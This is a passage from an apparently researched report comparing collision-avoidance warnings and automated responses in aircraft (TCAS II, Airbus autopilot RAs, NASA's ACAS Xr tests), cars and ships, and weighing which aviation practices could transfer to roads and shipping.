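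Drivers might also become careless once they know the car can brake for them. In *Long-Term Driver Adaptation to a Forward Collision Warning System with Automatic Braking*, Nodine (2016) reported on 38 drivers under 30 who drove Cadillacs with both functions, some for a year. In about 300,000 miles, the cars gave 6,035 warnings and braked automatically 58 times, about once every 5,200 miles.

The predicted number of near-crashes fell from 2.7 in a driver's first 1,000 miles to 0.6 in the last 1,000 of 18,000. The reason is unclear, because the drivers did not slow down or leave longer gaps. They may have become used to an unfamiliar car. No comparison group drove the same cars without the system, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the system. The fall gives some reassurance that drivers didn't cancel out the benefit by driving more dangerously, but it doesn't show how they would cope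 if the brakes failed.

### How Airbus flies RAs automatically

Airbus has connected TCAS II to the autopilot and to the flight director, which displays bars showing the pilot how to pitch and bank the aircraft. According to Airbus, a traffic advisory (TA) arms the function and an RA engages it. The autopilot then aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the green band. If the crew is flying by hand, the flight director shows the same target. After "Clear of conflict", the aircraft returns towards its selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute.

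The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time and follow the RA by hand. If the function fails to engage, the pilot disconnects both the autopilot and the flight director and flies to the green band as on any other airliner.

The main advantage of the autopilot is that it avoids the slow and weak responses that are common among crews. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* says that the autopilot starts the manoeuvre within 3 to 5 seconds, at 0.15 to 0.25 g. In the earlier example of a climb RA 25 seconds before the closest approach, it gains roughly 435 to 510 feet, about the same as the 460 feet gained by a pilot who responds exactly as TCAS II assumes. A pilot who takes 12 seconds to respond gains only 285 feet.

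The European air traffic research programme SESAR simulated what would happen if other manufacturers' aircraft also had such a function. Its *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* found significant safety benefits if the automatic response began within four seconds. An autopilot that took the full five seconds would miss that limit. The benefits appeared whether half or all of the aircraft with TCAS II had the function, and whether those aircraft followed every RA or only as many as crews follow by hand.

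SESAR also tried issuing RAs three seconds later, with an automatic response after two seconds. The aircraft starts manoeuvring at the same moment as one whose pilot takes the standard five seconds, but TCAS II has three more seconds to detect whether the threat has gone. The simulations showed further operational benefits, including RAs that pilots would find more acceptable. However, a pilot who has to fly such an RA by hand also starts three seconds later, which at the usual climb rate leaves the aircraft 75 feet lower than it would otherwise have been.

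Airbus's companion function, TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP), prevents RAs caused by aircraft levelling off near other traffic. If a TA sounds when the aircraft is close to its target altitude, TCAP makes the autopilot slow the climb or descent early. In the earlier example of an aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, halving the rate doubles the projected time to reach the other aircraft's altitude from 30 seconds to a minute, which is usually too long to trigger an RA.

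TCAP acts on a TA, even though pilots are told not to manoeuvre on one. This is reasonable because the aircraft stays within its clearance and an unnecessary reduction in climb rate delays the climb by only a few seconds. TCAP could also prevent many RAs. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an estimate that two simple level-off situations cause more than half of all RAs in Europe. SESAR found in simulations that the new altitude-capture method was very effective at avoiding undesired RAs, did not reduce safety and barely changed the aircraft's path.

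### Evidence from airline service

Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of RAs. This shows that most of these crews were willing to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, but not how well it performed or how much separation it achieved. Airbus did not state the number of RAs, but at the short-haul rate of one per 3,300 flights there would have been only about 40. Long-haul aircraft may have a different rate.

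Independent evidence would have to come mainly from airlines. Radar studies such as Michalski and Drozdowski's record how an aircraft moved but not whether the autopilot was flying it. Flight data recorders capture both, so airlines could compare automatic and manual responses to the same type of resolution advisory at similar altitudes. They would also have to count the cases in which crews disconnected the autopilot, because omitting them would make automatic responses look better than they are.

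The function has spread slowly, which has limited its benefit. When Airbus published its account, only just over 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had it activated, although some of the others already had the necessary equipment. Airlines with mixed fleets must train pilots in both procedures. Even pilots who fly only equipped aircraft need training in both, in case the function fails.

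IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, set out its own conditions in a position paper, *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2014). It called for a warning before any automatic change to the flight path, a way to disengage the autopilot before or during an RA, and no automatic manoeuvres below 1,500 feet. That floor is higher than the existing cut-off for RAs, so under IFALPA's conditions, lowering the RA limits after the Potomac collision would not give crews automatic help at the low altitudes where they have least time to respond.

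### NASA's comparison of manual and automatic RAs

The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Smith, Rorie and colleagues compared manual and automatic responses to its RAs in *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*. Twelve helicopter pilots flew a simulated electric aircraft through 10 encounters in each condition. In both conditions, they had to ignore ACAS Xr's earlier, milder alerts and wait for the RA. NASA software carried out the automatic manoeuvres.

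| Result | Pilot flies the RA | Software flies the RA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to begin the manoeuvre | 2 seconds on average | Within 1 second |
| Encounters breaching the wider safety margin | 65 of 120 | 68 of 120 |
| Near midair collisions (NMACs) | 0 | 0 |
| Average change of heading | 95 degrees | 83 degrees |
| RAs the pilot did not fully follow | 8 | 9 |
| Workload, on a scale from 6 to 42 | 12.4 | 11.5 |

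Automation made little difference to safety here because the pilots already responded very quickly. They knew RAs were coming, received them one after another and had no controller to talk to. Smith and colleagues expected the response times to be about the fastest possible with those controls. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much automation would help a surprised or busy pilot.

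The pilots disengaged the automatic RA manoeuvre in 8 of the 120 encounters, mostly because they were getting too close to the ground. This version of ACAS Xr had no information about terrain. They disengaged the automatic return to course more often, in 14 encounters, usually because the aircraft was about to turn back towards the traffic it had just avoided. On a five-point scale, they rated the effectiveness of the automatic RAs at 4.0 and of the automatic return at 3.6. Seven of the 12 pilots preferred automatic RAs to manual ones.

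In a third condition, the pilots could respond to the earlier alerts, which showed the headings and vertical speeds to avoid but left the choice of manoeuvre to them. They breached the wider margin in only 9 of 120 encounters, and 97 encounters never reached an RA. The study's design partly explains the difference, since pilots in the other conditions had to wait. Still, giving a person more time and information can sometimes help more than automating the response in the last few seconds.

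*Assessing Helicopter Pilots' Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*, a second simulator study, shows why terrain matters for automatic execution. Rorie, Smith and colleagues had six pilots fly 60 encounters each by hand. In most conditions, the pilots did not fully comply with 10% to 18% of RAs. In one condition with a hovering aircraft, they did not fully comply with 40%, because ACAS Xr advised descents close to the ground. Automating those RAs would have raised compliance, but it would also have prevented pilots from refusing them, and some of those refusals may have been right.

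### The ACAS Xr flight test

In October 2023, NASA tested ACAS Xr on a helicopter over Long Island Sound while a second helicopter flew scripted conflicts against it. Rorie and Smith describe 33 planned encounters, one of which they had to discard, in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*. Depending on the encounter, either software or the pilot flew the resolution advisories (RAs). Two NASA pilots took turns responding, and each helicopter also carried a safety pilot.

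The pilots never overrode an RA, although they considered the guidance unacceptable in three encounters. In one, ACAS Xr commanded a right turn that changed the helicopter's direction by 122 degrees, the same way the other aircraft was going. In the other two, it commanded a climb, then a level-off, then another climb, although the pilots thought they did not yet have enough separation to stop climbing. They said this switching made the system seem unreliable.

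The pilots' compliance is weak evidence that the advice was good. Rorie and Smith suggest that the pilots may have let the manoeuvres continue because they could see the other helicopter and knew they were in a controlled test. The scripted paths also guaranteed some separation even if nobody acted, and all the flying was above 1,500 feet, so the pilots had no need to refuse a manoeuvre to avoid terrain. In a separate encounter, the test conductor stopped the run after ACAS Xr issued a level-off advisory to one helicopter while the other was still descending towards it.

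The automation itself made one error. ACAS Xr had advised a climb and a turn together, then withdrew the turn, but the software kept turning the helicopter. The pilot noticed and reported it by radio, and the engineers soon found a fix. A supervising pilot can catch this kind of fault because the helicopter's movement doesn't match the display. When the system advises too large a turn, the error is harder to reject because the aircraft is doing exactly what the display shows.

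When the pilots flew resolution advisories (RAs) by hand at cruising speed, they responded in 2 seconds on average. At 20 knots they took an average of nearly 7 seconds to begin the manoeuvre, but they also had to accelerate, an instruction missing from the spoken alert, and were busy setting up the encounter. These averages come from two responses at cruising speed and three at 20 knots, but they suggest that automation would help most when the pilot's workload is high. The test software could not fly RAs automatically at 20 knots.

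### What remains to supervise

When the autopilot flies the RA, the pilot has to check that the function has engaged and that the vertical speed reaches the green band, and take over if either check fails. A pilot who waits five seconds for the autopilot to respond and then needs three more to take over starts climbing after eight seconds. In the 25-second example, the aircraft then gains about 385 feet instead of 460, which is tolerable and still better than many manual responses achieve.

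A driver cannot supervise automatic brakes in the same way. If a driver approaching a stopped vehicle at 100 kilometres per hour notices 2.3 seconds before impact that the brakes have not engaged, and takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car hits the vehicle at about 80 kilometres per hour. Drivers therefore have to watch the road and brake as if the car had no automatic brakes. They can more easily cancel needless braking, in many cars by pressing the accelerator, although a surprised driver may take a second or more to do so.

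Watching for rare failures is difficult even for motivated people. In experiments that Norman Mackworth began during the Second World War, observers looking for occasional jumps of a clock hand missed more of them after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation* described how automation also leaves people the cases it cannot handle while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them.

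That objection is less serious for RAs than for ordinary flying, because pilots get little practice with RAs anyway. A short-haul pilot receives one about every eight years. If the automatic function failed in one RA out of 100, the pilot would see a failure about once in 800 years of flying. Pilots therefore have to get the skill from a simulator whether or not the airline automates RAs. Airbus cites a recommendation to practise the TCAS procedure at least every three years. Some of those sessions should include an automatic function that fails to engage or stops during the manoeuvre.

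EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes AI that assists a person (level 1), AI that works with a person as a team (level 2) and advanced automation that decides and acts with little or no human supervision (level 3). This classification has little direct bearing on TCAS II, which follows written rules, or the approved ACAS Xa, which reads a fixed table, because neither uses machine learning. A future system that used machine learning would still need a separate check on whether its user has enough time to intervene, since the right to disconnect it is of little use in the last two seconds.

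## Which lessons carry from one kind of vehicle to another

Researchers have long recommended that carmakers and shipowners learn from aviation, but most of their comparisons concern automation that controls the vehicle. A driver with a forward collision warning still steers and brakes, so lessons about people who have handed control to automation may not apply.

### The case for borrowing from aviation

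In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) summarised the best-known comparison, a paper he wrote with Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins. People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods, so Norman considers it misguided to require drivers to be ready to take over from an automated car. He estimates that a driver needs at least 10 seconds to notice a problem and work out what is happening. At 60 miles per hour, the car travels about 880 feet (270 metres) in that time. Highly trained pilots can take minutes to do the same, but at cruising altitude they usually have that much time.

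Norman later withdrew one of the paper's aviation examples, the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at a French air show. The paper had described the crash as a fight for control that ended when the automation flew the aircraft into trees. John Lauber, an aviation safety expert, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown so low and slowly that the aircraft could not clear them. The argument about drivers does not depend on this case, but the mistake shows how easy it is to misread an accident from another field.

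*What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) argues that warning systems alone did not make airlines safe. The United States required terrain warnings from 1974 and traffic warnings from 1993, but neither requirement immediately lowered the airline crash rate. The rate reached its present low level only after airlines began teaching pilots how automation works, how it affects their attention and how it changes their job. Casner and Hutchins want drivers to learn the same three things.

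The timing is weak evidence that training deserves the credit. Midair collisions are a small share of airline crashes, so even a perfect traffic warning would barely have changed the total number of crashes. Katz and colleagues report that the midair collision rate for jet airliners fell almost a hundredfold between 1970 and 2025, to about one per 650 million flight hours. But better radar, transponders and procedures also contributed, so neither trend isolates the effect of TCAS II or of training.

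Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, reviewed 74 studies, of which 41 concerned roads, 21 aviation, 9 ships and 3 railways. They considered a finding transferable if studies of at least two kinds of transport agreed, or if one field had studied it widely and no obvious difference would stop it from applying to another. By this standard, the dangers of relying too much on automation apply to all four kinds of transport. The researchers call their assessment preliminary. It identifies lessons that could plausibly transfer, but testing them requires trying the practice in the new setting and measuring the result.

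### A binding duty to follow the advice

Pilots are almost always required to follow a resolution advisory (RA). This rule works because the RA prescribes a specific manoeuvre, the other aircraft receives compatible advice, and TCAS II usually has better altitude data than either crew. Obeying an unnecessary RA does little harm, and the collision at Überlingen showed the danger of letting pilots choose whether to follow one.

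Forward collision warnings meet none of these conditions. They prescribe no manoeuvre, the car behind receives no message, and the driver's judgement of the hazard is often more reliable than the radar. If the truck drivers in the study by Svenson and colleagues had been required to brake for every stationary-object alert, they would have braked needlessly almost every time. The US braking rule puts the duty on manufacturers, who must fit automatic brakes.

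Ship officers must already follow the COLREGs. A second duty to obey the software would help only if the software always applied those rules correctly, and even senior courts have disagreed about which rule governed a collision. Officers also usually have minutes to check the advice, so there is less to gain from obeying it instantly. For both cars and ships, the case for such a duty rests only on an analogy with aircraft.

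### Separate caution and command alerts

Aviation's two levels of alert, the traffic advisory (TA) and the RA, work because pilots learn a different response to each.

In *Comparative Analysis of Standard Operating Procedures Across Safety-Critical Domains*, Bashatah and Sherry (2025) compared how clearly the cue to act is specified in 15 airline procedures, 6 procedures from the Tesla Model 3 manual, including one for its forward collision warning, and 8 hypothetical procedures for a spacecraft airlock. They judged the cue ambiguous in 48% of the Tesla steps and 15% of the airline steps. An airline procedure might specify a red light and its position on a panel, while the car manual might mention only a chime, which can have several meanings.

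In their simulations, people failed to complete the Tesla procedures in time in 3% to 63% of cases, depending on the procedure. People did much better on procedures with clear cues than on those for forward and blind-spot collisions. The researchers took the response times from general studies of human performance, so these are not observed failure rates. The Tesla sample had only 25 steps. The comparison supports giving each urgent alert its own sound, as the truck study also suggested.

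Graded alerts have been partly tested in road vehicles, but the highest level is still not a command as it is in aviation. A car could issue a "brake" alert, but steering might be the better response.

In 2010, IMO adopted standards that divide alerts on a ship's bridge into emergency alarms, alarms, warnings and cautions. These categories rank urgency but do not prescribe a manoeuvre. Baldauf, Benedict and colleagues (2011), in *Collision avoidance systems in air and maritime traffic*, found the handling of collision alarms on ships unsatisfactory, partly because the alarms used fixed limits and little of the data available on board. After comparing the alarms with TCAS, they proposed using fast simulations to adapt the limits to the situation.

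TCAS II varies its warning time with altitude. A ship's system would need to vary it with how quickly the ship can turn or stop and how much room it has to do so. Under the same fixed limits, a loaded tanker and a small ferry get the same warning time, although the tanker needs to act much earlier. Adapting the warning time to each ship, without copying aviation's numbers, seems more promising than copying the resolution advisory (RA) itself.

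### Recurrent simulator training

Airlines can train pilots for resolution advisories because the correct response is specific, pilots work for an organisation with access to simulators, and regulators require regular checks. But repetition alone is not enough. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe two studies in which pilots handled abnormal events well when the events occurred as they had in training, but badly when they occurred in a new and unexpected way.

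One experiment in the same review used a simulator to test training with a forward collision warning on 28 experienced drivers. None of those who had practised with the warning crashed, compared with 20% of those who had only read about it and 40% of those who knew nothing about it. Each group had only nine or ten drivers, so even the gap between none and 40% could arise by chance about one time in twelve. The result is encouraging, but it does not show how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to real roads.

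Few drivers would return to a simulator every year, and Papadimitriou and colleagues doubt that the time and cost would be feasible. Casner and Hutchins cite evidence that even simple introductory advice has lasting effects on how drivers use automation. Such advice could cover which functions a car has and what they do. In a survey they describe, up to 20% of drivers did not know whether their own car had a particular function. A "lane-keeping" system may steer continuously, intervene only when the car leaves its lane, or just sound a warning. A short demonstration when someone buys or rents a car would be a realistic substitute for airline training, though it would not give drivers the regular practice that pilots get.

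Ships meet more of the conditions, since officers already train in simulators and hold professional certificates. In one simulator study, trained deck officers recognised an autopilot fault that untrained ones missed. The study tested whether officers could detect a failure, but not how they would respond to a recommended manoeuvre.

*Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022) draws on studies with 65 bridge officers and 16 operators of shore traffic services. The thesis describes a gap between how designers intend people to work with decision support and how they actually work. A course that teaches only the manufacturer's intended procedure could therefore leave officers unprepared for how they will use the system in traffic.

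### Routine analysis of recorded responses

This works in aviation because the equipment reports each RA automatically, RAs are rare enough for an airline to review every one, and crews can explain their actions without fear of punishment. The analysis has changed design as well as training. According to Katz and colleagues, it showed where TCAS II's logic conflicted with normal traffic patterns, which helped ACAS X's developers reduce unwanted alerts.

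In *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?*, Hart urges carmakers to share safety data as the aviation industry does. Cars can record warnings, but there would be far too many to review. The Cadillacs in Nodine's study gave about one warning every 50 miles. Americans drive almost 3 trillion miles a year, so at that rate their cars would give about 60 billion warnings. Researchers would have to examine samples, as Svenson and colleagues did in their truck study. That study shows that sampling works on roads, but it was a research project, not a permanent programme. Carmakers and the US government already pool crash data, which can show whether a system prevents crashes but not how drivers responded to its warnings.

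Shipping has several incident databases, and large ships carry data recorders, but investigators mostly use the recordings after accidents. *Shield human factors taxonomy and database for learning* (2023) notes a lack of detailed public guidance on how to investigate human factors in maritime incidents, and cites an assessment that rated maritime organisations less mature than aviation ones in this area. The European project SAFEMODE brought together airlines, shipping companies, manufacturers and regulators to develop common methods and an online design platform, according to CORDIS's *Human factors transport modes collaborate to reduce accidents*.

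Such databases help investigators learn from reported incidents, but they do not show how often officers sensibly reject an alarm or advice. A shipping company could start by saving each decision support recommendation, the officer's response and the tracks of nearby ships. On most voyages, a ship meets few enough others that the company could review the closest encounters individually.

### Coordinated manoeuvres

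TCAS II can coordinate avoidance maneuvers because two aircraft need only move in opposite vertical directions, and rules require compatible equipment on most airliners. Cars have only a few seconds to react, little room to the side and no way to move vertically. In 2017, NHTSA proposed requiring new cars to broadcast their position and speed to each other, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. Even that system would have supported only warnings and would not have coordinated which way each car should swerve.

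Partial adoption would also limit the benefit. If equipped cars replaced one car in twenty each year, a quarter of cars would have the system after five years, but only about 1 in 16 encounters would be between two equipped cars.

Ships have more time and space to manoeuvre than cars, so a maritime version of TCAS looks more plausible. Air Freight News' *Shipping needs to look to airline industry 'TCAS' functions* (2025) called for one after the container ship Solong hit an anchored tanker in March 2025. That collision is weak evidence for coordinating manoeuvres between ships, because the anchored tanker could not have taken part.

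### Why TCAS does not transfer directly to ships

Altitude makes collision avoidance much easier for aircraft. *Using PNT integrity information for a maritime traffic alert and collision avoidance* explains that aircraft measure altitude with simple, robust air pressure sensors. Only the difference between the two aircraft's altitudes matters, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Ships cannot climb or descend, so they must turn or change speed.

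Choosing compatible turns for two aircraft is harder than having one climb and the other descend. Katz and colleagues explain that two aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, both left or both right, while in an overtaking encounter they should turn in opposite directions. In a crossing encounter, the best combination is less clear.

On a collision course, a small turn to starboard shifts the closest approach one way if the other ship is ahead of the beam (the line straight out from the ship's side) and the opposite way if it is behind the beam. Turns in the same direction therefore add together if each ship is ahead of the other's beam, but small ones work against each other if one ship is behind the other's beam. When a ship is almost exactly on the beam, a slight error in its bearing can change which of these effects is expected.

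Horizontal coordination is still possible. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large unmanned aircraft, uses a separate table to decide which way to tell the other aircraft not to turn, left or right. But this coordinates only one pair of vehicles, and ships often have to avoid several others at once. In the Chalmers scenario off Halland, advice that was reasonable for each ship could have brought two of them into a new conflict.

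The COLREGs also constrain what a ship's system can advise. If it advised the stand-on vessel to turn early, that vessel could break the rule that the officer on the other ship is relying on. *Comparative review of collision avoidance systems* (2018) overstates the difference between ships and aircraft when it describes aviation as having no manoeuvring regulations. Under ICAO's rules, when two aircraft converge at about the same height, the one with the other on its right must give way, much as at sea. TCAS II can disregard these roles because a climb and a descent separate the aircraft whichever has the right of way.

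A German project tried to deal with these problems through negotiation. Denker and Hahn (2017), in *MTCAS*, describe a three-year project to develop a Maritime Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Its software was meant to:

1. collect planned routes, ship characteristics, water depths, traffic rules and information from shore traffic services
2. predict each ship's movements and suppress alarms that the prediction showed to be false
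3. show each captain its assessment, ask for confirmation and send that confirmation to the other ships
4. calculate a set of evasive routes that worked together, which each master could accept or decline

TCAS II normally leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot, although Denker and Hahn contrast TCAS with their own system, MTCAS, by stressing that MTCAS would not issue steering commands. A more important difference is that the masters would be asked to agree under MTCAS, whereas TCAS II units coordinate without input from either crew. Ships have time for the joint calculation that TCAS II avoids.

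Exchanging complete routes could remove the uncertainty about turns and allow one solution to cover several ships. But agreeing on routes takes time, and in the earlier crossing example, taking six minutes to agree would reduce the passing distance after a 30-degree turn from 1.55 miles to about 1 mile. If one officer declined or did not answer, each officer would have to return to the COLREGs with less room to manoeuvre.

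Negotiation also fails with vessels that lack the equipment. If half of all ships had it, both ships would have it in about a quarter of two-ship encounters, and all three in an eighth of three-ship encounters. MTCAS could try to predict what a fishing boat or yacht would do, but could not get its skipper to accept a route. Accurate shared routes also depend on satellite positions, which interference can corrupt, so Denker and Hahn planned to combine several sensors.

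The 2017 article sets out aims but gives no trial results. The closest test is the simulator trial of route exchange by Aylward and colleagues, in which ships passed further apart but officers broke the COLREGs more often. Sharing routes therefore solves part of the coordination problem, but it creates a new problem when officers treat a plan as permission to ignore the rules.

The exchange of confirmations between ships may be the most promising part of MTCAS. It could reveal that two officers expect to pass on different sides, as happened before the Andrea Doria collision. Researchers could test this exchange separately because it would not require the software to choose a manoeuvre.

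### What aviation could borrow in return

An aircraft could adapt its alerts to where the pilots are looking, as a car with a driver-facing camera could. The benefit for RAs would probably be small, because many pilots who do not follow an RA have noticed it but prefer to rely on what they can see of the traffic. Adapting TAs is more promising, because a crew busy with an approach may miss the early warning. The system could repeat the traffic's position if neither pilot had looked at the display or outside toward the traffic. It should not silence an RA, even if camera data suggest that the pilots are attentive. This idea is also an analogy, and it needs better evidence even in cars.

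Ships' displays suggest that cockpit displays could also show the reasons for advice when crews have time to read them. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, a 2026 paper on supervising autonomous ships, discusses contrastive explanations, which compare the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative. Reading one during an RA would take seconds that the pilot needs for flying. After "Clear of conflict", however, the display could explain that TCAS II had projected that the aircraft would climb through its assigned altitude. A crew that understood why it had received an apparently needless RA might trust the next one more. An airline could test this by giving explanations to some crews and comparing their later responses with those of other crews.

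In *Driving aviation forward*, Banks, Plant and Stanton propose that aviation learn from shared control in cars, where the driver and the automation can both influence the vehicle's movement. For example, a lane-keeping system may nudge the steering wheel but let the driver override it. A similar function in an aircraft could make the controls harder to move in the direction an RA forbids. That might prevent some wrong-way responses, but it would also resist a pilot who rightly refused an RA because of terrain.

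Banks and colleagues found little research on shared control in aviation, and they acknowledge that shared control does not prevent overreliance in cars. Before the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey.
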